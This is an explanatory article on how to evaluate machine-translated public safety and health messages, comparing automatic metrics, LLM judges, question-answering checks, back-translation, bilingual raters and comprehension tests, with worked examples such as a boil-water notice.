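# Evaluating machine-translated safety messages with back-translation, bilingual raters and comprehension tests

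## What it means for a translated warning to be accurate and understood

Public bodies and hospitals use machine translation to put warnings, health advice and care instructions into other languages. The software may be a dedicated translation model or a general large language model such as those behind ChatGPT. The practice predates both. From 1977 to 2001, a rule-based system called Météo translated Canadian weather reports between English and French, handling about 80% of the material and passing the rest to people (Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym, 2026, *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*). Canada had plenty of people who could read both languages, but a city health department that publishes in Vietnamese or Tigrinya may employ nobody who can read the result.

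*From Binary to Bilingual*, a paper by Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025) on the US National Weather Service's translation programme, reports that about 68.8 million US residents, one in five, spoke a language other than English at home as of 2022. USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* puts the figure for 2025 at 74.2 million people aged five and over. Many of them do not need a translation, since 63.1% say they speak English "very well". The other 36.9%, some 27 million people, meet the Census Bureau's definition of limited English proficiency. Of the 74.2 million, 44.9 million speak Spanish, 3.8 million Chinese and 2.0 million Tagalog, and the rest speak many less common languages. An agency can usually find a colleague who reads Spanish, but not one who reads most of the other languages. One aim of the Weather Service's programme is to fully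 automate translation for forecast offices without bilingual staff.

Often the alternative to an imperfect translation is no translation, which is also dangerous. According to Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues, the earliest casualty that a US government report linked to language barriers occurred in a 1970 tornado in Lubbock, Texas, which disproportionately hit the city's Spanish-speaking community. A test so strict that no translation passes would leave people without warnings in their language.

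### A boil-water notice, from source text to action

Suppose a town finds bacteria in its water supply and issues this notice:

> Do not drink the tap water until further notice. Boil water for one minute before use.

The English notice is the source text, and the language it is translated into is the target language. The notice can protect a household only if the translation keeps the meaning of the source text and the reader understands that meaning and acts on it.

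A translation can go wrong by dropping a single word. Without "not", the first sentence becomes "Drink the tap water until further notice." A careful reader might notice that this conflicts with the instruction to boil water in the second sentence, but a hurried reader may drink the water without boiling it.

An accurate translation can still be too hard to read. "Refrain from ingestion of the reticulated supply pending further advisory" means the same as the first sentence of the notice, and a translation could be just as faithful, but many householders would give up on it. *Making messages effective for all* (2023), an article on flood warnings in south-east Queensland, cites an Australian government estimate that 44% of people in the country have a low reading level, and adds that many strong readers do not understand the operational language of emergency services either. The difficulty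 often starts in the source text. A New York City emergency manager told Anni Fordham, an Australian emergency-communications specialist, that the city's emergency managers had learned to write a simpler English version before sending anything to translators (*Beyond barriers*).

A single regional word can keep readers from understanding a warning. A Spanish version of the notice might call tap water *agua de la canilla*, as people commonly do in Argentina and Uruguay, but elsewhere in the Spanish-speaking world *canilla* usually means the shin. The Weather Service had the same problem with its own human translators. Forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, had long written *tronada* for "thunderstorm", but when the agency polled bilingual staff of various backgrounds, it found that Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise the word. It switched to *tormenta eléctrica*. *Tronada* was correct in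 Puerto Rican Spanish, so a Puerto Rican translator checking the text would have passed it.

A translated warning also needs to convey the urgency of the original. "It is advisable not to drink the tap water for the time being" is easy to read and roughly right, but a parent might still let a child have a glass of it. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) translated 100 short disaster scenarios from English into 29 languages with a small version of Meta's NLLB-200 translation model, then had both people and a language model, Llama 3.2, rate how urgent each one was. In October 2025, Llama rated a report of a major gas leak "Critical" in English, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. The human raters, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, mostly gave the translations about the same rating as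 the English. A few scenarios did fall from "Critical" to "Not Urgent", which Ticona and Anastasopoulos tentatively attribute to poor translations of words such as "immediately". Llama's inconsistent ratings are probably due as much to its weakness in languages such as Marathi and Amharic as to any change in the wording, so the evidence that machine translation weakens urgency for human readers is limited to a few cases. Still, poor translations of such words could plausibly make a warning seem less urgent, and checking only for factual errors would miss this.

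An error at one step does not always carry through to the next. In October 2024, Ayvazyan and colleagues used GPT-4o in ChatGPT to translate an Australian government text on surviving an earthquake into Chinese and Spanish. They then asked translation students, who saw only the translation, what each passage that looked faulty meant.

- The Chinese verb for "cover" was a poor choice, since it tends to mean covering fire in war or war games. Even so, 94% of the Chinese speakers understood that they should find something to shelter under.
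- "Proceed cautiously", advice to drivers once the shaking has stopped, became a Spanish phrase that 73% read as "keep being cautious" and only 25% as "drive on". Staying in a parked car carries little risk.
- "Do not use a doorway" came out in Spanish with the word for "door". Only 44% understood that they should not shelter under the door frame, and the authors class this error as potentially life-endangering.

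These percentages come from passages chosen because they looked bad, so they don't represent the whole text. They do show why we can't use the number of translation errors to measure how many readers are in danger.

### Adequacy, fluency and critical errors

Evaluators judge a translation's adequacy and fluency separately. Adequacy is how fully and correctly it conveys the meaning of the source text. Fluency is how natural and grammatical it is, regardless of the source. If the original warning is "Do not drink the tap water until further notice," the translation "Drink the tap water until further notice" is fluent but inadequate because it reverses the instruction. A clumsy translation such as "Water of tap no drink until new notice" would still keep a family from drinking unsafe water.

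For safety messages, a critical error is one that could lead a reader to a harmful action or omission. Researchers often define the term by the state of the text instead. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) uses an older definition, "issues that render the content unfit for use", where the distortion is bad enough to make the text incomprehensible or lose its essential message. The five-point scale in *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) is closer to what an emergency manager needs. Its top three grades count as usable, and the lowest of those covers translations that convey the necessary information but might need verification afterwards. However, its bottom grade groups critical errors with gibberish and output in the wrong language. The difference matters for a boil-water notice, because people who receive gibberish know that something is wrong and can ask a neighbour,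 while people who receive a notice that is missing the word "not" have no reason to ask.

Many tests also compare the machine's output with a human translation, called a reference translation, which can itself contain errors. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, annotators re-examined reference translations from FLORES+, a widely used test set, and found critical errors in 13 sentences in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, 4 in Japanese, 1 in South Azerbaijani and none in Asante Twi. They judged only one of the Jinghpaw sentences fully correct.

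Jinghpaw is a low-resource language, meaning that translation systems have little digital text in it to learn from. Such languages tend to get the worst translations and the least reliable references, and an agency's staff are least likely to be able to read them. Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested four openly available systems on human-translated COVID-19 material in 30 languages. The best result for Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, was 16.76 on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation (NLLB-200, June 2025), and the authors treat any score under 20 as a substantial loss of information. The systems also did worse out of English than into it, which is a problem for public bodies because their warnings mostly start in English.

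### Why an average score suits safety messages badly

Suppose a hospital tests a translated leaflet of 100 sentences with a program that scores each sentence from 0 to 100. Ninety-nine sentences score 90. The other has lost its "not" but still scores 70 because every other word is in place. The average is 89.8, compared with 90 if that sentence had kept its "not" and scored the same as the rest. Even a score of zero for the faulty sentence would only lower the average to 89.1. The 99 good sentences don't protect a patient who follows the faulty one, but they make the error almost invisible in the average. Critical errors are also rare enough in many language pairs that a short test may not contain any.

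Averages across languages have the same defect. NLLB-200 averaged 32.4 over the 30 languages in Ticona and Anastasopoulos's test, about twice its Tigrinya score. The average is therefore of little use to a town with Tigrinya-speaking residents, which needs the Tigrinya score. Some individual scores look odd (5.63 for Latin American Spanish against 44.98 for Nigerian Fulfulde), which may point to a fault in the test data or set-up. The Tigrinya score is easier to believe because the other three systems scored even lower on that language.

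Fluency makes translation errors harder to notice, because it removes the awkward wording that would prompt a second look. After the comprehension questions, Ayvazyan and colleagues gave their students the English original and had them revise the translations by hand, then compare their revisions with ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's new Chinese version of the doorway instruction was still ambiguous, since it can mean "don't stand at the door". Yet 44% of the Chinese-speaking students thought it better than their own, a quarter called it more idiomatic, and only 5% called it misleading or wrong. The researchers suspect that the natural style hid the imprecision. Residents who see only the translation have much less information for spotting such a problem than these trainee translators, who also had the English original.

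### The Swiss evacuation case

Emergency planners most fear a translation that reverses an instruction. Fordham reports that when practitioners in Switzerland were testing automated translation, one piece of translated evacuation advice directed people towards the danger. Nobody acted on it because it was a test. Fordham adds that human oversight would have caught the error, but this is true only if the person checking could read the target language.

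The account is second-hand and omits the system, language pair and date. Fordham heard about the case during a research fellowship that included over 100 expert interviews in four countries. The published summary of that research, Fordham (2025), in *Beyond Barriers*, does not include the case, and no Swiss agency appears to have published its own account. The case is good evidence that such a reversal can happen, but it does not show how often.

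Better-documented near misses come from Australia. Before their earthquake study, members of Ayvazyan's team ran focus groups on warnings about bushfires, sharks and contaminated water that had been machine-translated into Chinese, Greek, Arabic and Dari, and found errors that could have led to deaths. Generative AI systems made two of the same major errors, but no longer made them three months later, so a translation system's test results mean little without the system's name and the date of the test.

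Swiss authorities write alerts in software with a built-in translation assistant, according to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Polyalert system* (2025). On 30 June 2026, the English feed of Alertswiss (2026) carried notices with tags that appear to mark machine translation from German or French. Most read well, but one drought notice for the Basel area banned taking water "for public use". The German term, *Gemeingebrauch*, means the ordinary use that anyone may make of a river without a permit, but an English reader could easily conclude that filling a private watering can was still allowed. A Zurich notice without such a tag gave the label "Fire ban" and a general description of the fire risk in English, but left the ban itself, including the 50-metre distance from the forest edge, in German.

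### Four ways of checking

Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022) point out in *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* that people mostly use machine translation because they do not know one of the two languages, so they struggle to judge the output. Four methods are meant to address this problem. They differ in what they observe and in who must be able to read which texts.

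In automatic scoring, a program judges the translation. An automatic metric usually compares the translation with a reference translation, while quality estimation uses only the source text and the translation. A town hall can use either method without staff who read the target language, although someone who reads both languages must have produced any reference translation. Both methods measure features of the text, not whether readers understand it.

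In back-translation, a person or a second run of the software turns the translated notice back into English, and staff who need to know only English compare the result with the original. They are reading a translation of the translation, so an error made on the way back can look like an error in the translated notice, and a good guess on the way back can hide a real one.

A bilingual expert rater, either a professional translator or a specialist fluent in both languages, reads the notice and its translation side by side and judges adequacy and fluency directly. Because the rater already knows what the notice is supposed to say, they may find an unclear sentence easier to understand than a resident would.

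In a comprehension test, residents who read the target language see only the translation and answer questions such as "Can you drink water straight from the tap today?" They need no English, but the organisers need someone who can write the questions and score the answers in the target language. Asking people whether they have understood is a poor substitute. Several of the 20 US clinicians whom Mehandru and colleagues interviewed described patients who said yes to everything the doctor told them and then voiced their doubts to a nurse. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the person will boil the water. Natural Hazards Research Australia's *The role of AI in multi-language emergency warnings* lists a project, still in planning, to study how translation quality affects what communities understand and how they respond.

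## Automatic scores and question-answering tests

Automatic scoring is the cheapest of the four methods and takes only seconds. How much an agency can trust the score depends on how the program calculates it.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, the best-known automatic metric, dates from 2002. It counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues still used it as a baseline in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025). WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups test translation systems and the programs that score them.

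For each length from one to four words, BLEU takes the share of the translation's word sequences that also occur in the reference. These shares are $p_1$ to $p_4$. The score is their geometric mean, multiplied by a brevity penalty $BP$:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

If the translation has at least as many words as the reference, $BP$ is 1. If it is shorter, with $c$ words to the reference's $r$, then $BP = e^{1 - r/c}$. Without the penalty, a translation that stopped halfway through the sentence could still get a perfect score.

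Suppose the reference is "do not drink the tap water until further notice". (The example is in English for convenience.) One system drops the "not" and another paraphrases:

| Sequence length | "do drink the tap water until further notice" | "avoid drinking water from the tap until you hear more" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 of 8 match | 4 of 10 match |
| 2 words | 6 of 7 | 1 of 9 |
| 3 words | 5 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
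| 4 words | 4 of 5 | 0 of 7 |

The four shares for the first translation multiply to 4/7, whose fourth root is 0.869. The translation has eight words against the reference's nine, so the brevity penalty is $e^{-1/8}$, or 0.882, and BLEU is about 0.77. The paraphrase is long enough to avoid the penalty, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so it scores 0. Most software smooths such zeros into small positive numbers. With the default smoothing in SacreBLEU, a widely used implementation, the paraphrase scores about 0.10, far below the 0.77 for the first translation, which tells people to drink the water.

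This is a slightly unfair test of BLEU, which is meant for whole test sets. BLEU pools the counts from hundreds of sentences, so the penalties for unlucky paraphrases tend to even out between systems. But pooling makes the missing "not" even harder to detect.

A later metric, chrF, compares sequences of one to six letters instead of whole words, so "drinking" gets some credit for containing "drink". It is therefore better suited to languages in which words take many endings. It also gives extra weight to how much of the reference the translation covers. On the example, chrF still scores the dangerous sentence without "not" higher than the paraphrase, at about 0.89 against 0.34, though the gap is narrower than with BLEU.

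### Metrics trained on human ratings

COMET is a neural network that converts the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, which tend to be similar when the meanings are similar. Its developers trained it to predict the ratings people gave earlier translations. The most often cited version, COMET-22, was trained on ratings collected at WMT between 2017 and 2019 and on one other collection. Google's MetricX-25 also predicts human ratings, but it is built on a much larger language model, Gemma 3, and its training ratings go up to 2023. A paraphrase that shares few words with the reference can score well on either metric.

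Any weakness in the reference makes both less reliable, and human references no longer reliably rank above machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed WMT's human ratings and found that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs from 2024. For its 2026 evaluation, WMT (2026) planned to use as references only machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected.

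CometKiwi, a metric related to COMET, does quality estimation, so it needs no reference translation. This is usually the only practical kind of automatic score for a public body, because an agency that already had a trustworthy human translation of today's warning would publish it.

### Language models as judges

A general large language model can also score translations, and researchers call a model used this way an "LLM judge". For the 2025 evaluation, Lavie and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, the same prompt requesting a quality score for each passage, with no training on examples.

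Some judges also list the errors they find. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) presents TransRubric, a judge that labels each problem by type and severity before giving a score out of 100. The team used it to examine 5,000 real-world translations by its earlier model, Hy-MT2-30B-A3B, and reported an accuracy problem in 56.0% of them and an omission or addition in 21.2%. It then used the same judge on its new model, released in November 2026, and reported 43% fewer translations with mistranslations and 74% fewer with omissions or additions.

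A list of suspected errors is more useful to a hospital than a score alone, because someone can pass it to a translator, but the list may be wrong. In the 2025 evaluation, programs that had to mark the exact words in error and rate how serious each error was did much worse than people, and their accuracy varied widely between language pairs.

### Planted errors: negations, omissions and names

Researchers test how a metric treats a particular kind of mistake by building challenge sets, in which they plant that mistake deliberately. REBEAL, from November 2026, does this for translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. Unusually, Kim and colleagues put the errors into the reference and left the machine translation unchanged. If the altered reference says the opposite of the translation, the translation's score should fall.

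When the researchers added or removed a negation, the score moved the wrong way in only 2% to 7% of segments, depending on the metric, but the drops were small. MetricX-24, which uses a 25-point scale, dropped by an average of 1.16 points for a reversed negation and by 8.10 points for typing errors scattered over 30% to 90% of the reference. For xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors, the drops were 0.073 and 0.326. Most readers can still work out what a text full of typing errors means, so for a safety message, the reversed negation should get the larger penalty.

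The design also tests omissions indirectly. In one condition, the researchers appended a neighbouring segment to the reference, so the translation appeared to have left something out. All five reference-based metrics handled this well, and the MetricX-24 score dropped by 7.23 points. However, a whole missing segment is hard to overlook, so this result is weak evidence of whether the metrics would detect a missing "not" or "unless".

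Since the errors are in the reference, the source text still agrees with the translation, which may keep the score up for a metric that compares the two. If the translation itself had lost a negation, both the source text and the reference would contradict it, so COMET or MetricX scores might drop more than REBEAL suggests.

Kim and colleagues found that when the reference contained the wrong names, chrF gave the translation a higher score in 98% of segments, by 43 points on average. Changing names alone can't plausibly do that. GPT-5.5 wrote the altered references, and it may have also brought their general wording closer to the machine translations. The learned metrics also did worst on names (MetricX-24 scores moved the wrong way in 23% of segments), but it is hard to say how much of this reflects a real weakness in the metrics.

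REBEAL has no separate category for numbers. This omission matters because a wrong dose or boiling time may differ from the right one by a single digit. Reversing a negation lowers scores only slightly, so a wrong number seems likely to have a small effect too.

### How researchers test the metrics

A metric is only useful if it agrees with people, so the standard test compares its scores with human ratings. At WMT, annotators mark the errors in each translation and then usually rate it from 0 to 100. At system level, the organisers check whether the metric ranks two translation systems in the same order as the human raters did, across everything the systems translated. At segment level, they make the same comparison between different translations of one passage, typically a paragraph.

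| Scorer | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore (compares word meanings with the reference) | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi-22 (no reference) | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| LLM judge: GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026 (no reference) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

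The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues, and the 2026 figures come from the official WMT26 results, as reprinted in *Hy-MT3*. Figures can be compared within a column but not across columns, because the language pairs changed and the segment figure went from the share of translation pairs that the metric ordered correctly in 2025 to a correlation between score differences in 2026.

In the 2025 results, LLM judges were best at ranking systems, but on single passages they did worse than chrF, which only compares letters. The test passages were longer and deliberately harder than in earlier years, and the reversal surprised the organisers, who could not fully explain it.

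By 2026 the language-model judges led on both counts. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well, and both were far ahead of COMET-22 and chrF on single passages. TransRubric, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored slightly higher still in Tencent's own test. Advice based on the 2025 results or on the COMET generation of metrics is now out of date, and an agency that wants an automatic score should get it from a recent language model.

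Human ratings are noisy, which limits how well any metric can do. Tencent's team had ten annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. TransRubric's consistency doesn't make it accurate, since it could make the same mistake in every run. When choosing the better of two translations, TransRubric agreed with the experts' final verdict 59.9% of the time, and the average annotator did so 54.7% of the time. Both figures are low, though many of the pairs were presumably close in quality.

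Training translation systems to score well on a metric can also make that metric less reliable. When Lavie and colleagues excluded the systems most likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement with human judgments rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed. An agency should therefore avoid judging a system by a metric that the developers used to build it.

### From ranking systems to trusting a sentence

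A metric can rank systems very well and still be almost useless on a single sentence, because random errors cancel out over a large test set. Suppose system A is 2 points better than system B on every sentence, and the metric's score for each translation is off by a random amount, typically 15 points. Over 900 sentences, the typical error in each system's average shrinks to half a point, and the metric scores A higher than B more than 99% of the time. On one sentence, it scores A higher only about 54% of the time.

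The 2025 results show the same pattern. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems, but when comparing translations of the same passage, it ordered only 49% of the pairs correctly (counting ties). A control program that read only the translation, without the source text, also got 49%. Such a program can measure fluency but cannot detect a missing "not". Results on single passages have improved a lot since then, but Gemini 3.6 Flash's 2026 correlation of 0.736 still leaves almost half of the variation in the human ratings unexplained.

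Lavie and colleagues tested whether automatic scores could catch the worst translations, which they defined as those a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. In Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, many of these were in the wrong language, dialect or script. For each scoring program, the researchers chose, with hindsight, the cut-off that best separated the worst translations from the rest. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of the worst translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were among the worst.

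- In Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, Claude 4 reached 73%, CometKiwi 55% and MetricX-25 49%.
- In Egyptian Arabic the second rater reached 98% and Claude 4 77%, which sounds respectable until one sees that a control program that never looked at the translation got 76%. Disasters were so common there that raising the alarm almost every time worked nearly as well.
- In Russian nobody did well, including the second human rater at 13%. People evidently disagreed about which Russian translations were disasters.

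An agency has to pick the cut-off in advance. For 2026, WMT (2026) added a task similar to the agency's problem, in which systems label each passage as error-free or not so that the error-free ones can go out without further human work. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry that used GPT-5.4 to score each passage. They found that two set-ups could separate sound translations from faulty ones about equally well but differ in how much a slightly wrong cut-off affected their results, so they chose one that tolerated small errors in the cut-off. They had suitable human ratings for only two language pairs, English to Chinese and English to German. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they took 2,000 passages and planted random errors in half of them, a stopgap that they admit is nowhere near real test data.

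An agency with a cut-off score that works for Spanish may not be able to use it for Tigrinya, because translations of equal quality can get different scores in different languages. In *XQ-MEval*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to rescale the scores to correct for this.

### Medical and emergency text

WMT's 2025 passages came from news, short stories, social media and video transcripts. Health leaflets and evacuation orders are a different kind of text, and Lavie and colleagues note that trained metrics do worse in subject areas they haven't seen.

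Two studies of texts outside WMT's usual range show that a good result at WMT doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) compared English translations of investor information from 33 Japanese companies. Experts and users preferred the output of a language model given instructions about purpose and audience, while a reference-free metric gave higher scores to a conventional translation system. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) had keen readers compare published translations of novels with ones made by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages. CometKiwi, MetricX and a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge all gave the machine versions higher average scores, and the scores correlated weakly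 or negatively with the readers' choices. Novel readers care about style far more than people reading a boil-water notice do, so this doesn't show that the metrics would miss a factual error.

There is some direct evidence for medical text. *ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) simulated decisions to accept or reject translations from BioMQM, a collection of biomedical translations in which professional translators have marked the errors. The right decision was to reject any translation with a major or critical error. Decisions based on xCOMET without a reference were right 64% of the time at best, and those based on MetricX 60%. None of these evaluations includes a comparable collection of emergency warnings, so how well the metrics work on warnings is largely unknown.

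### AskQE: questions about a single sentence

Ki and colleagues ran that simulation to test their own method. They consider an English speaker who must decide whether to send out a French translation they cannot read. A score of 0.7 does not help this person much. It is easier to act on a question about the message that has different answers in the original and the translation.

AskQE works in five steps:

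1. GPT-4o extracts short factual statements from the source sentence, and a second program throws out any that contradict it. About three remain on average.
2. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, writes questions based on the sentence and these facts, usually three or four.
3. The same model answers each question from the source sentence.
4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the model answers the questions again from this back-translation.
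5. A program measures how much the two answers to each question overlap, from 0 to 1, and averages the results.

Suppose the translated notice omits the "not", so that the back-translation reads "Drink the tap water until further notice". The answer to "Can residents drink the tap water?" is "No" according to the source text and "Yes" according to the back-translation, so this question scores 0. The answer to "How long does this apply?" is "until further notice" in both, so this question scores 1. The average is 0.5, and the first pair of answers shows the error.

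The results depend heavily on the questions. "What should residents not drink?" presupposes the prohibition, so a model might well answer "tap water" from either version. The main version of AskQE again uses F1, this time on the words that the two answers share. Like BLEU, this measure can penalize paraphrases, even in short answers. "Until further notice" and "until you hear more" mean the same but share only one word, so they score about 0.29.

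Ki and colleagues first tested the method on planted errors. They created a collection called ContraTICO by having GPT-4o damage professional translations of COVID-19 material into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. Each translation was damaged in eight ways, five minor and three critical. The average overlap was 0.815 for spelling mistakes and 0.496 for changes to the meaning of a word or phrase. AskQE had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", which is a drawback for warnings because they have to keep their urgency.

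On the natural errors in BioMQM, the differences almost vanished:

| Worst error in the translation | Average overlap (F1) |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.736 |
| Minor | 0.720 |
| Major | 0.700 |
| Critical | 0.688 |

The average scores are in the right order, but those for neutral and critical differ by only 0.048, about a seventh of the gap between spelling mistakes and changed meanings in ContraTICO. With averages this close, a cut-off could separate the groups cleanly only if the scores within each group hardly varied. The best version of AskQE had a weak correlation of 0.265 with the professional translators' ratings, though Ki and colleagues report that this was higher than for xCOMET and MetricX.

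In the simulated decisions, AskQE was right 75.75% of the time. The next best method, which compared the back-translation with the source text using BERTScore, was right 68.85% of the time. Accuracy can mislead here, because if three-quarters of the translations in a set are acceptable, approving every one is 75% accurate. It also treats rejecting a good leaflet and publishing a dangerous one as equally bad. The "users" in this experiment were a statistical rule that sorted the scores into two groups, so it didn't test whether real people decide better with such questions in front of them.

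Llama 3 and GPT-4o are both well behind the models of late 2026. A current model would probably write better questions and recognise that "until you hear more" is a correct answer, so the 2025 figures may understate what the method can do now. AskQE would still depend on back-translation, however. Ki and colleagues hypothesise that a good system adds new errors when translating back more often than it hides existing ones, which would make AskQE too cautious rather than too lenient.

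### Questions about a whole paragraph

Some errors are noticeable only when sentences are read together, as when "it" in the third sentence of a leaflet refers to the wrong medicine. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applies question answering to paragraphs, using a method called TREQA. A language model writes reading-comprehension questions about the source text or a reference translation, then answers them from that text and from the translation being tested. A trained program scores how closely the answers match in meaning on a five-point scale, which avoids AskQE's trouble with paraphrase.

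TREQA's other novelty is that the model can compare several translations and write questions about the places where they differ. These questions are more likely to reveal an error. However, this version of TREQA needs at least two translations, and it is better for choosing between them than for deciding whether any of them is safe to publish.

Fernandes and colleagues tested TREQA on literary passages translated into English, using it to pick the translation that experts preferred. With GPT-4o and a reference translation, TREQA chose correctly 65.0% of the time, compared with 62.2% for COMET, a difference of five out of 180 comparisons. Without a reference, its best result was 57.8%, compared with 55.6% for xCOMET. On a second set, which compared Google Translate with published human translations, a judge that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet just to list errors beat every version of TREQA in all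 three languages. TREQA is therefore competitive with ordinary metrics, but there is little evidence that questions work better than scores, and none of it comes from safety messages or from translation out of English.

The method is also somewhat unstable. The order in which the model received the translations could bias the answers. The questions could also change from run to run, even at settings meant to prevent this, because of tiny differences in how the graphics processors did the calculations. An agency might therefore reject a translation in one run and pass the same translation in another.

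No human reader takes part in AskQE or TREQA. "Comprehension" here means that a language model could extract the right answer, and language models are unusually good at making sense of bad text. A model that has processed thousands of boil-water notices may give the correct answer from a garbled sentence that would baffle a householder. Fernandes and colleagues tried to limit this by requiring answers copied word for word from the English text, which stops the model from inventing facts. The model can still extract the right answer from a sentence that a tired parent would misread.

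## Back-translation compared with direct checks of the translation

AskQE uses a program to compare the original with the back-translation. Most people who use back-translation compare the two texts by eye, and people did so long before hospitals had translation software. The psychologist Richard Brislin set out the method in 1970 for researchers who wanted to ask people in different countries the same questions.

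### From questionnaires to one-click checks

Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, describe the basic procedure, which has four steps:

1. A translator puts the questionnaire into the target language.
2. Someone translates the result back into the original language.
3. The researchers compare this back-translation with the original.
4. They correct the translation where the comparison has exposed a fault.

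A different translator must do the second step without seeing the original. Otherwise the back-translation may reproduce what the questionnaire was supposed to say. Researchers who compare depression scores in Denmark and Britain, for example, need to know that a difference comes from the people and not from the wording.

Health researchers adopted back-translation widely. Bundgaard and Brøgger (2018), in *Don't fix bad translations*, report that the medical field treats it as the gold standard for checking translated tests and questionnaires. Translation scholars have paid it much less attention. A search for the term returned 1,330 records in the medical database PubMed but only 37 and 68 in two translation research databases, though PubMed is far larger.

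Back-translation by a person works only if the translator reproduces mistakes, which goes against a translator's training. A translator was once asked to put a Danish patient questionnaire into English, with no further explanation. One phrase in the Danish meant "whether the information was credibility". Someone who did not recognise the job as a back-translation would have written "credible", and the Danish patients would have received the faulty version. A 2005 review of 12 guidelines found little agreement on how to do a back-translation. In its own guideline, the World Health Organization asked for conceptual rather than linguistic equivalence, which encourages translators to correct such errors.

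Machine back-translation takes seconds. A nurse pastes an instruction into a translation website, copies the Spanish result and has the site translate it back into English. The same system usually does both translations, so there is no independent second translator. The nurse also can't complete the fourth step, because only someone who reads Spanish can tell whether a difference comes from the Spanish or from the translation back into English.

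### How a back-translation can mislead

The translation is either good or bad, and the back-translation either looks right or looks wrong. That gives four outcomes:

| | Back-translation looks right | Back-translation looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Translation is good** | Correct approval | False alarm |
| **Translation is bad** | Hidden error | Correct alarm |

Behr and Hanke give real examples from questionnaires. In one, back-translation correctly revealed an error. An English question about charities mentioned "campaigning", but the German translator used *Wahlkampf*, which means an election campaign, and the back-translation had "election campaigning".

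A false alarm occurs only when translating back into English introduces an error or different wording. For example, a question about "a club, society or an association" came back as one about "an association, a collective or a federation". The translation was fine, but someone comparing the two English versions would have reason to doubt it.

Hidden errors are more dangerous. The back-translator may repair the text, as with "credibility", or pick the harmless meaning of an ambiguous word. For example, a German translation of "I have felt downhearted and depressed" used *depressiv*, which suggests the illness more strongly than "depressed" does. It came back as "low and depressed", which looks right because English uses "depressed" for both the illness and an ordinary bad mood.

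A literal translation can be nonsense in the target language and still return the original wording when translated back. Machine translation researcher Harold Somers showed this in 2005 with the idiom "tit for tat", which came back intact from a bad translation. Similarly, the safety message "Run the tap for two minutes" might become *corra el grifo durante dos minutos*, where the verb suggests sliding the tap along. A word-for-word back-translation would still produce "Run the tap for two minutes".

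Some faults can't appear in the English back-translation. The regional phrase *agua de la canilla* comes back as "tap water" even if the notice is for Mexican readers, who use a different phrase. Staff also learn little from back-translation about whether a sentence is too hard for its readers, since a difficult Spanish word may come back as an easy English one.

### One hundred patient instructions

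Researchers at the University of Arizona measured how often each outcome occurs. They collected 100 typical patient instructions, each up to three sentences long, from 88 clinicians. In January 2016 they used Google Translate to translate each one into Spanish and back into English. That version of the system is no longer in use, so its error rate is out of date, but the study is still one of the few to check both the translation and the back-translation for safety.

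Experienced bilingual clinicians and certified translators judged whether each Spanish text and each back-translation contained an error that could harm a patient. In their discussion, the researchers sorted the instructions into four groups, which don't quite match their separate safety tally. In that tally, 9 Spanish texts and 5 back-translations were unsafe, and 11 instructions had a problem in at least one of the two, so 3 were unsafe in both (9 + 5 − 11 = 3).

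| Spanish | Back-translation | Number in the discussion | Number implied by the safety tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 90 | 89 |
| Good | Bad | 2 | 2 |
| Bad | Good | 6 | 6 |
| Bad | Bad | 2 | 3 |

Back-translation exposed two of eight badly translated instructions by one count and three of nine by the other, missing six in both. These numbers are too small to estimate the detection rate precisely. Two out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

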